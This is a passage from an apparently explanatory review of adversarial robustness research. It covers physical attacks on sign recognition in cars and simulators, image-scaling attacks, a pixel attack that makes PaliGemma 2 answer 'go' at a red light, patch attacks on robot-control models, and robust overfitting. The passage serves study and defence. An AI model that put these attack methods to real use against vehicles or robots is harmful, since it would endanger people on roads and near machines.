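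More reasoning does not reliably make models less sensitive to perturbations. It increased GPT-5.4's loss from wrong keys from 9.3 to 14.7 points, though with so few questions this difference is only weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from three word-level edits fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points when it wrote out its reasoning. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also reports mixed results for models that judge recorded behaviour: reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent across paraphrases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less so.

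### Are these problems harder to define and evaluate?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in "Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress" that research on attacks has become less rigorous since it moved from image classifiers to language models. An image test has a fixed limit on how much the input can change, a correct label and a loss to maximise. Attacks on language models usually have no such limit, and their success often depends on a vague property of free text that another language model has to judge. Tests of whether a prompt can bypass a model's refusals don't measure robustness to small perturbations, because they accept any prompt and have no original answer to preserve.

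Part of this argument does not apply to questions with fixed answers. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, so nobody has to judge whether the output is harmful. Rando and colleagues accept that researchers could define narrow problems for language models, such as bounded changes to a sentence, and recommend such problems for scientific work.

Setting bounds is still difficult. Romanou and colleagues put typing errors in about half the words and Zhu and colleagues in a tenth, so the two sets of results cannot be ranked together, and there is no standard budget. An edit can also alter a problem in ways the test's designers did not intend, as the typing errors in numbers and the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic did. The altered MNIST digits showed the same flaw in image tests. There, a tester can reduce the budget until people no longer see a different digit, but in text even a one-character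 edit can alter the problem.

Evaluation is also harder in some respects. GPT-4o both wrote Romanou and colleagues' paraphrases and served as a judge of their quality, although human raters checked a sample. Companies can also change commercial models without notice, and they rarely give outsiders access to gradients. Romanou and colleagues named the exact version of GPT-5 they used, but this helps others repeat the test only while OpenAI keeps that version available.

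Rando and colleagues' most important distinction is between average and worst-case performance. They accept that newer models may fail less often on average but see hardly any progress against the worst inputs. The random edits in the 2026 studies can test only the claim about average performance, which remains unsettled for typing errors.

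## From altered pixels to physical objects and whole systems

The attacks described so far edit the numbers that enter the model. Someone who wants a passing car to misread a road sign can only change the sign itself, which the car's camera then photographs from a distance and angle the attacker does not control. Other software shrinks or crops the image, tracks objects from frame to frame and decides whether to brake. Each of these stages can cancel the effect of a perturbation or make it worse.

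### What printing and photography do to a perturbation

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the obstacles to fooling a classifier by altering a real road sign. Distance, angle and light change constantly. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background, whereas digital attacks usually change the whole image. Printers cannot reproduce every colour. A change too faint for the camera to pick up has no effect, so a physical perturbation has a minimum useful size, while digital tests set only a maximum.

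In the earlier two-input model, with the score 2a − b − 0.4, changing each input by 0.1 lowered the score from 0.2 to −0.1. If the camera registers only half of each change, the score falls to 0.05 and the label stays correct. The attacker would then have to change each input by more than 0.133 to cause an error.

### Searching over many conditions at once

Expectation over transformation, the averaging method that testers use against randomised defences, began as an answer to this problem. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it to find one altered object that fools a classifier under many viewing conditions. At every step, the program averages over simulated pictures with random conditions, such as a rotation, a brightness level and some camera noise. The search maximises

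E[ log P( c | t(x′) ) − λ · d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

Here c is the wrong label the attacker wants, t is a randomly drawn condition, and x and x′ are the original and altered versions. The function d measures how different the two look in a colour space designed to match human vision, and λ sets how much that difference counts. For a solid object, t is a program that renders the object from a random viewpoint. For a given viewpoint, each pixel is a weighted sum of the object's surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

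The team 3D-printed a turtle that an ImageNet classifier should label "rifle" and a baseball that it should label "espresso", then took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints:

| Object | Intended wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Two objects are too few to estimate how often the method works, but in simulations with 200 combinations of object and target label, it succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Perturbations generally had to be larger to work across a wider range of conditions. The average change per pixel was about 100 times as large for the simulated 3D objects as for flat images, where the perturbations had to work across a narrower range of views.

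### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues confined the perturbation to part of the sign, so that it could pass for graffiti. Their attack minimises

λ · ‖M·δ‖ + N + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), c ) ]

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. N penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. J is the loss for the intended wrong label c, averaged over pictures xᵢ of the sign under different conditions. Tᵢ adjusts the sticker to match the sign's position in each picture. Some of the pictures were real photographs, because simulations can miss physical effects. To place the mask, the team first let the search alter the whole sign under an L1 penalty, which concentrates the changes in a few places. They then put the stickers in those places.

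The target label was "Speed Limit 45". The team photographed the altered stop signs from 15 positions, up to 40 feet away, and filmed two of them with a phone on a car moving at up to 20 mph:

| Change to the sign | Success from fixed positions | Success from the moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers forming the words "love" and "hate" | 66.7% | Not reported |

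These results made the stop sign the best-known example of a physical attack, but the target was a small classifier that the team had built to distinguish 17 types of sign, with 91% accuracy. The team also cropped every image to the sign by hand before classification. With partly random crops, the black and white stickers produced the intended label only 70% of the time on average, and any wrong label, including the intended one, 90% of the time.

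A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene before it can label it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not fool the detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their attack to one detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) described an attack that places a dotted sticker on the camera instead of altering the sign.

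Localised patches of this kind are large perturbations under the usual norms. *PhysPatch* (2025), a paper on attacks against driving models that combine images and text, sets a patch size of about 1% of the image for two of the attacks it compares. Turning 1% of a 224 by 224 photograph from black to white gives an L2 length of about 39, while the customary limit is 3.5. A model can therefore pass the usual test and still be vulnerable to a patch. Patch tests instead limit the altered area and let the colours inside it change freely.

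### Four commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from best-selling US brands, all from 2023 or 2024, to find out whether such attacks work on cars in general. NDSS, a peer-reviewed security conference, published the study in 2025.

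The team printed stop signs and 25 mph signs with patterns meant to make them undetectable, then drove four cars past them at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. Because the manufacturers keep their software secret, the team designed the patterns to fool two public detectors and relied on them to work on the cars too. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which made five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three published attacks and two detectors gave 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

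Every car recognised the unaltered signs on every run. The attacks mostly failed:

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, from Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful combinations each worked in all three runs and hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published record never worked, although the team's reproduction of it had matched the original result on a public detector.

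Three failures are weak evidence about any one combination, because by the formula for counting failures under random noise, they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. The tests also covered only one low speed, in bright sunlight. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure includes all sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four. The study shows that patterns designed for public detectors rarely worked on these cars, but not how the cars would fare against an attacker who had their software.

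### How memory changes the success rate

Three of the four cars stored a detected sign until they had driven past it. When the team showed a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot, these cars still responded as if the sign were there.

This makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to plant a false one. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let fⱼ be the attack's success rate in stretch j. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed in every stretch, while a false sign has to appear in only one:

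hidden sign: f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

false sign: 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − f_m)

If the attack succeeds half the time in each of five stretches, it hides a sign on 3.1% of approaches but causes a false detection on 96.9%.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied these formulas to success rates they had measured with printed signs. With full access to the detector, SIB's hiding attack succeeded on 87.1% of frames, about three times the rate of its false-sign attack. With memory included, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for the false sign, so a tester who counted only misread frames would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous.

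The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but the same print in the same light will probably succeed or fail in neighbouring stretches together. That would make hiding a sign easier and planting a false one harder than the formulas imply. Memory also does not explain which cars resisted the attacks, since the car without memory resisted all six altered stop signs and the only car that failed had memory. The team did not try false signs on the cars, so the predicted effect on those attacks is untested there.

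### When a model's error reaches the wheels

An earlier study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), tested whether missed detections make a car run a stop sign. The researchers filmed printed signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often four detectors found them. They then dropped detections at the same rates in a driving simulator, which ran the tracking, planning and control software of a complete system. The simulated car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed. None of the five attacks tested made the car run the stop sign, although the most effective had a success rate of 71.2% on the detector alone.

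The timing of the misses mattered more than their number. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres away from it, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

Much of the full system's apparent tolerance, suggested by the contrast between 71.2% and zero, comes from a poor measure of the detector. The 71.2% is an average misdetection rate over nine distance ranges, and beyond 20 metres that detector found no stop signs even without an attack. The same average for the unaltered sign was 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still cites the result as a misdetection rate above 70% that did not affect the full system.

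The zero also doesn't mean that the system is safe. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and how large the sign appears as the car approaches, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70 percentage points.

Other parts of a car's software can directly override the model's output. In the preprint *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three driving programs in the CARLA simulator. The attacker knew the weights of the vision model but not the rest of the program, and could place one printed patch in the scene. Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs if the search for a patch accounted for the simulator's lighting and the camera's resolution.

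Patches designed to steer the car off course were less effective. They changed the path predicted by a program called TCP, but the car stayed in its lane. If the predicted path points too far from the next GPS target, TCP steers towards the target instead. When the researchers switched this rule off, the same patches pushed the car out of its lane. A second program, NEAT, stayed on course even without its GPS rule, probably because its controller smoothed out the error. The researchers calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. But they tried the patches at only two locations, and note that such rules can cause driving errors when there is no attack.

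A system may also tolerate fewer errors than these examples suggest. In other CARLA simulations, *AD²* (2026) found that disturbing only some of the camera frames degraded driving significantly. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* also cites road-surface patches that made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

### Failures before the image reaches the model

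Most image models require a fixed input size, so other software first shrinks the photograph. Some scaling methods ignore most of the pixels. If a program keeps every fourth pixel in each direction, only one in 16 affects the result. An attacker can change only those pixels in a photograph of a cat so that they form a picture of a dog. People who view the photograph at full size still see the cat, but the shrunken image that the model receives shows the dog.

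*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that an image-scaling attack would work even against a network with no adversarial examples, because the network correctly labels the scaled image it receives. A robustness test that starts from images already at the model's input size cannot reveal this fault, and neither can a certificate that covers only the network.

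A simple remedy is to use a scaling method that averages every pixel in an area, so that no small set of pixels determines the result. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes these attacks as easy to detect and defeat, and found that only some of the preprocessing methods in popular machine-learning software were vulnerable by default. The operator still has to check which method the deployed system uses, because the legal duty applies to the system rather than the model.

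### A red light that reads "go"

A vision-language model converts an image into tokens, adds the tokens of a written question and generates an answer. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, published in 2026, demonstrates an attack on one such model, PaliGemma 2. Given a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", the model answers "stop". The attack uses PGD to alter the pixels so that the score for "go" rises relative to the score for "stop":

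| Step | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 |

By step 20, the model assigns "go" more than 3,000 times the probability of "stop". The same method also made it output "eject". Unlike a classifier with two labels, a language model can output any word in its vocabulary, including words the rest of the system cannot handle.

The example proves that this failure exists for one image when the attacker has the complete model and can edit the digital file. It gives no success rate over many images, and no car acts on the answer. NVIDIA also tried a patch, but calls it too brittle to work as a physical sticker because it would need pixel-perfect placement. The peer-reviewed experiment with the printed turtle supports NVIDIA's suggested remedy, expectation over transformation. The simulated stop-sign tests, also peer-reviewed,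 are a reason not to assume that a wrong answer leads to a wrong manoeuvre. *PhysPatch* uses a broader sample of 1,000 driving scenes, but only the first frame of each, so it too tests responses to still images.

### Patches in a robot's view

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movement commands. A robot that executes these commands without further checks has no safeguard like the GPS rule that overrode the steering patches.

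In a study published at ICCV 2025, a peer-reviewed conference, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked versions of OpenVLA, an open model that controls a robot arm. At each step it chooses small changes in position and rotation, each from a range of 256 values, and whether to open or close the gripper. An ordinary attack counts any wrong choice as a success, but a neighbouring value moves the arm almost exactly as intended. The researchers therefore measure

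action error = |executed movement − correct movement| / largest possible error

and average it over the movements they attack. If the correct value lies in the middle of the range, 128 steps from either end, choosing its neighbour gives an error of 1/128, or 0.8%. One of their attacks pushes each movement towards the far end of its range. The search also rotates and distorts the patch at random, so that it still works when the camera's view changes.

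Small coloured patches in a robot's camera view raised the rate of failed tasks by up to 100% in simulation and by 43% in real-world tests. These figures don't measure how often a failure would be dangerous, because leaving a can on the table and knocking it into someone each count as one failed task.

Newer attacks require the attacker to know less. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) design a fixed patch from only the first part of a robot's run, and report much lower task success in simulation and on real robots. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes attacks meant to make the model produce a particular action the attacker has chosen, including attacks by someone who can observe only the model's predicted actions. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) seeks a single patch that works on several models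 and disrupts the robot's handling of objects the attacker has chosen. The search for this patch simulates perspective and objects that partly block the patch.

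## Why a robustness score does not carry over to other perturbations or other data

Patterns that fooled public sign detectors mostly failed on commercial cars. A robustness score can depend just as heavily on the conditions of the test. Written out with those conditions, robust accuracy is

R(f, D, S) = P[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S ], for (x, y) drawn from D

D is the source of the images, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. After the test, the model may receive new images from D, images with perturbations outside S, or images from a different source. Each change can lower the score for a different reason.

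*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, 2025) builds this dependence into its definition of robust accuracy, which is always relative to a threat function and a threshold on its value. The threat function measures how close a perturbation comes to changing the true label of a given image. A norm gives a perturbation the same size on every image, but a threat function can rate it as harmless on one photograph and harmful on another.

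### New images from the same source

A model can resist attacks on nearly all its training images and still fail on many new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Its robust accuracy was 47% on the test images, about 50 points lower than on the training images. Its clean accuracy on the test images was about 87%, so most of the errors appeared only under attack.

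The gap can widen as training continues. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it peaked at 56.8% shortly after the training program first reduced the size of its weight adjustments, then fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss under attack on the training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. Ordinary training of large networks rarely has this problem, and developers often train for as long as they can.

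The same decline occurred on four sets of images under L-infinity attacks:

| Images | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Rice and colleagues continued training a publicly released robust ImageNet model with the same settings. The model lost more than half its robust accuracy, so a published score holds only for the exact weights tested. A provider who trains the model further has to test it again, even if the new training also uses adversarial examples.

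The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training where robust accuracy on separate images was highest. The choice of when to stop also explains most of the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, while plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same type of network under the same 20-step attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

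Using the test images to choose when to stop training leaks information into the score, so those images no longer provide an independent check. The leak was small in this case. A smaller network scored 53.3% with the stopping point chosen on the test set, and 53.1% with it chosen on 1,000 images held out from the training set. Since held-out images work almost as well, testers have no reason to use the test set for this.

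Other standard remedies, including penalties on large weights, hiding part of each training image, and blending pairs of images, did not beat early stopping on their own. Larger networks had higher robust accuracy but showed the same decline. Only extra data brought a clear further gain. Robust accuracy reached 59.8% with early stopping and 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier. Tamponi and colleagues cite evidence that poor training data causes robust overfitting and inflates scores against weaker attacks such as PGD.

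Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that a network can fit attacked training images almost perfectly and still perform well on new attacked images. Infinitely many large networks do so if the data are of good quality, the classes are well separated and the perturbations are not too large. Some gap between training and test performance is still inevitable. The proof constructs these networks directly, so it does not show that adversarial training would find one.

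### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues explain the gap with a model of the data simple enough for an exact proof. Each input has d values. Inputs labelled +1 average to a pattern θ, inputs labelled −1 average to −θ, and every value carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. The learner has to estimate θ from n labelled examples.

Suppose there are 10,000 values, the entries of θ come from a standard normal distribution, and σ is 5. Each value is then mostly noise, but one labelled example is enough to build a classifier with a clean accuracy above 99.9%. The classifier multiplies each value of a new input by the corresponding value of the example and adds up the products. In the sum, the noise largely cancels while the shared pattern accumulates.

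An attacker can now move each value by up to 1, a fifth of the noise. The proof uses the best estimate of θ from the n examples, z, which is their average shrunk towards zero. Given only those examples, a new input is normally distributed around z if its class is +1, and around −z with the same width if its class is −1. The attacker subtracts z from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. Both distributions are then centred at zero and identical, so no classifier can do better than chance.

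This works if no entry of z exceeds the budget. The entries of z have a standard deviation of

√( n / (σ² + n) )

With one example this is 0.196, and the largest of the 10,000 entries is around 0.8, which is within the budget of 1. With ten examples it is 0.53, and the largest entry is above 2, so this attack exceeds the budget. More data helps because it makes the estimate of θ too large for the attacker to cancel. A classifier built from the exact θ could be right almost every time under the same attack by relying only on values whose average is more than 1 from zero.

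In the general result, σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, so that one example still suffices for good clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for robust accuracy at a small budget ε then lies between two bounds:

c₁ · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c₂ · ε²√d

The constants c₁ and c₂ do not depend on d. The lower bound holds for every learning method, however much computation it uses. Learning from inputs with 100 times as many values takes roughly ten times as many examples. The attack also uses only one perturbation per class and does not depend on the classifier, which is another reason one adversarial example can fool several models.

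Photographs do not follow this simple distribution, so the theorem gives no figure for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but experiments are consistent with it. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. The later gains from hundreds of millions of synthetic CIFAR-10 images also fit the theory.

How much extra data a robust model needs depends on the type of data, even when clean accuracy is equally easy to achieve. In a second model, every input value is exactly 1 or −1. If an attacker can move each value by less than 1, the classifier can undo the attack by replacing positive values with 1 and negative ones with −1. One training example is then enough for robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues' networks needed much less data on MNIST when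 they included a similar step, but the step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A defence that does well on MNIST may therefore depend on a property that colour photographs lack.

### When resisting one attack weakens another

Training against one kind of perturbation can make a model worse at resisting another. The earlier example of fragile features shows how. It had 10,000 weak values, each with an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and one strong value that was always 1 or −1 and usually matched the class. Suppose a classifier adds up the weak values and gives the strong value x₀ a weight of a:

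score = a·x₀ + x₁ + … + x₁₀,₀₀₀

For a typical input of the first class, the score is a + 300. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 turns the weak values' total from 300 to −300 but barely changes the strong value. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 spends all of it on turning the strong value from 1 to −1. To stay correct, the classifier needs

under the L-infinity attack: 0.94a − 300 > 0, so a > 319

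under the L1 attack: 300 − a > 0, so a < 300

No weight satisfies both conditions, so a classifier that passes one test on typical inputs must fail the other, even with more training data.

Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh studied such conflicts in 2019 and trained networks on several kinds of attack at once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later tested this type of training on CIFAR-10 in *OODRobustBench*. They used L-infinity perturbations within the training budget of 8/255 and six other attacks. One of the six was an L-infinity attack with a larger budget of 12/255, and another was an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5. The other four did not use these norms. ReColor changes an image's colours, StAdv shifts its pixels slightly, and PPGD and LPA limit the change with a distance that a neural network computes to approximate human perception.

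| Training | Clean accuracy | Original L-infinity attack | Two other norm attacks | Four attacks without these norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity only | 83.4% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% |
| Four attacks, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 25.0% |
| Four attacks, highest loss | 84.0% | 25.6% | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| Perceptual attack with an added penalty | 72.5% | 29.4% | 33.6% | 55.0% |

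The models with broader protection had between 9 and 24 points lower robust accuracy under the original attack. The first model is a smaller network than the other three, so the differences do not measure the effect of training alone. The four-attack models were also trained on ReColor and StAdv, and the last model was trained on perturbations limited by a perceptual distance, so some of the attacks in the right-hand column were not new to these models. Their scores against entirely new attacks may be lower.

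### Predicting resistance to unfamiliar attacks

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's original score predicts its score under another attack. They fitted a straight line across many models and reported R², the share of the variation in one score that the line explains. R² was above 0.7 between different L-infinity and L2 budgets in every group of models. It was close to zero between L-infinity robustness and StAdv or LPA on CIFAR-10, so models that did better on the usual test were hardly any better at resisting these two attacks. ReColor was an exception among the attacks without norms, since the original score predicted resistance to it well.

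These attacks still require a search by someone with access to the model. Much simpler changes, such as small rotations, sideways shifts, crops and colour changes, also lie outside the usual budgets. Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2021) studied these changes in *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* and found errors within the training distribution. Other researchers had attributed such errors to gaps in the training data.

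Rotating or shifting a photograph can push part of the object out of view or leave an artificial border, so a wrong label in these tests may be reasonable. *Lost in Translation*, a study of modern image classifiers, uses outlines of the objects in ImageNet photographs to search only for movements that keep the whole object in the picture. Classifiers still do worse under these movements. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in a paper also called *Lost in Translation*, describe a method that makes a classifier completely robust, without further training, to circular shifts by whole pixels, in which pixels that leave the image on one side return on the other. However, a moving camera does not produce circular shifts.

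No list of attacks can be complete. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) created ImageNet-UA, a collection of attacks for measuring how robust models are to perturbations their developers did not anticipate. They argue that most researchers train and test defences against the same attacker, while developers of real systems are unlikely to have access to every attack those systems will face. Such a collection is a fair test only if developers do not train on the attacks in it.

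Even a slight change to a weak attack can matter. In a study from the University of Limerick, Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, modified the one-step attack FGSM. Their version transforms the perturbation slightly before adding it to the image:

x′ = x + T( ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)) )

Models that had resisted AutoAttack and ordinary FGSM were vulnerable to this variant. Amerehi and Healy conclude that defences may work poorly against attacks outside the threat model they assume, and that narrow tests can inflate robustness scores.

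If T moves the pattern one pixel sideways, the largest entry is unchanged, so the result stays within the L-infinity budget. A failure on the shifted pattern would mean that the measured robust accuracy was too high, because the original test was already meant to cover that perturbation. If T enlarges the pattern beyond the budget, the failure concerns a different threat model, and the original score may still be correct. A tester who repeats the attack should therefore measure the perturbation after applying T.

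### Attacks on images from another source

*OODRobustBench*, published in 2024 at the peer-reviewed conference ICML, is the largest test of whether models keep their robust accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data from a different source than the training set. Li and colleagues ran 60,700 evaluations on 706 robust models. They took 187 of the models from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves.

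The new images have the same classes as the originals, and a tester attacks them in the same way. Fifteen of the 23 data shifts are artificial corruptions in four groups:

- noise, in three forms
- blur from movement, poor focus, frosted glass or zooming
- fog, snow and frost
- changes in brightness or contrast, stretching, coarse pixels and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity. The other eight shifts are sets of newly collected or selected images, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. With the unchanged test set, this makes 80 attacked test sets per model. AutoAttack would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues used the MM5 attack, which gives similar results in about 1/32 of the time.

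The overall score gives the corruptions and the natural sets equal weight:

R_new = ½ · (average over corruptions) + ½ · (average over natural sets)

Each natural set counts for an eighth of the overall score and each corruption for a thirtieth. An operator who expects fog should look at the score for fog, because total failure on fog would lower the overall score by only a few points.

Average robust accuracy fell in every group of models, under new data and under the six other attacks:

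| Models trained for | Fall on new data | Fall under other attacks | Predicted ceiling, new data | Predicted ceiling, other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 18 points | 18 points | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 points | 42 points | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 27 points | 22 points | 43% | 52% |

The 42-point fall is partly due to perturbations much larger than those used in training, which would lower any model's score. The other attacks on the L2 models included some with an L2 budget of 1, twice the training budget, and some with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which allows an L2 length of up to 1.74.

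Robust accuracy falls on new data partly because models make more mistakes on unfamiliar images even without an attack. BDM, the model with the best original score, had a clean accuracy of 93.2% and a robust accuracy of 70.7% on the original images, but 76.0% and 44.4% on the new ones. The share of its correct answers that stayed correct under attack therefore fell from about 76% to 58%. If that share had stayed at 76%, robust accuracy on the new images would have been about 58%. Roughly half of the 26-point fall therefore comes from ordinary mistakes and half from greater vulnerability to attack.

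Li and colleagues report that models with higher original scores lose more, and conclude that progress on the usual test brings diminishing returns. Averaged over new data and other attacks, BDM lost about 31 points, while the weakest model in their table lost about 18. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) instead divides the average score on shifted data by the original score. By that measure the two models did about equally well, with BDM keeping 57% of its robust accuracy and the weakest model 58%. A gain on the original test still raised scores elsewhere, but by only a little over half as much.

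### How well the original score predicts the new one

For most data shifts, the R² between models' robust accuracy on the original data and on the new data was above 0.9. A tester who knows other models' scores on the new data can therefore predict a model's score on that data from its original score.

Li and colleagues extended the fitted lines to a model with perfect robust accuracy on the original images, which gave the ceilings in the table. The calculation is

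ceiling = slope × 100 + intercept

For CIFAR-10, we can approximate the ceiling on new-data scores from two models. BDM scored 70.7% on the original data and 44.4% on new data, and the weakest model scored 43.3% and 25.3%. The line through these points has a slope of 0.70 and an intercept of −4.9, so a model that scored 100% on the original data would score about 65% on new data. This is close to the 66% ceiling that Li and colleagues obtained from the full set of models.

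This ceiling is a long extrapolation, because no model in the comparison scored much above 70%. It is also optimistic in one respect, because at the limit of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted for the original images, the two-model line gives only 58% on new data. However, models trained with a new method could follow a steeper line and exceed the ceiling. Under some shifts, gains on the original test carry over especially poorly. For ImageNet photographs with added fog, the slope was about 0.1, so ten more points on the original test brought only one more point in fog.

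Prediction worked poorly for fog, contrast and noise, and for two natural sets, CIFAR10-R and ImageNet-A. It became even less reliable when Li and colleagues excluded the weaker models. The models that did not fit the line were mostly the strong ones, which developers are most likely to use.

Clean accuracy is no substitute for measuring robust accuracy on new data. The two had no evident relationship on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet.

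Four CIFAR-10 models show how the rankings changed. The final rank uses the average of the two shifted scores:

| Model | Original score | New data | Other attacks | Original rank | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
| AS | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 | 1 |
| HAT | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
| HE | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |

HAT's robust accuracy fell by 46 points on images with Gaussian noise, while the average model lost 9. This drop could not have been predicted from HAT's original score. Models trained with some advanced methods of varying the training images showed a similar but milder weakness.

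HE rose entirely because of its results under the other attacks. Its score on new data was almost exactly what the two-model line predicts, but under the other attacks it scored 46.2%, while the corresponding line predicts about 29%. Li and colleagues regard HE and AS as promising. However, they ran the same six attacks on every model without adapting them to each defence, so gradient masking could explain part of such a large advantage. An adaptive attack would test these two models better than another standard attack.

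### Corruptions and natural changes without an attack

Many operators have to deal with fog or a new camera, but not with an attacker. They need to know the model's ordinary accuracy on images changed in these ways, which a robustness score predicts less directly.

The fifteen corruptions come from ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark for ordinary accuracy, and its CIFAR-10 counterpart. Li and colleagues tested two leading methods from RobustBench's separate ranking for corruptions. The better one, CARD-Deck, had a clean accuracy of 96.5% on original images and 83.5% on shifted ones, compared with BDM's 76.0% on shifted images. CARD-Deck's robust accuracy was 1.0% on original images and 0.5% on shifted ones. It is therefore a better choice than BDM for an operator who expects bad weather but no attacker, but unsuitable for one who expects attackers.

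Adversarial training brings some benefit under corruption. Accuracy on clean images did not predict accuracy under Gaussian noise among ordinary CIFAR-10 models, but it did among adversarially trained ones, with an R² of about 0.8. Li and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training reducing the damage from noise, so that the models differ less in how much accuracy they lose.

Natural shifts involve real photographs from another source. A comparison by Taori and colleagues in 2020, and a later one by Miller and colleagues, covered more than 200 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. Across many of these shifts, accuracy on the new images followed accuracy on the original ones closely. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) explains the measure that Taori and colleagues derived from this pattern:

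effective robustness = actual accuracy on new data − accuracy that the trend predicts

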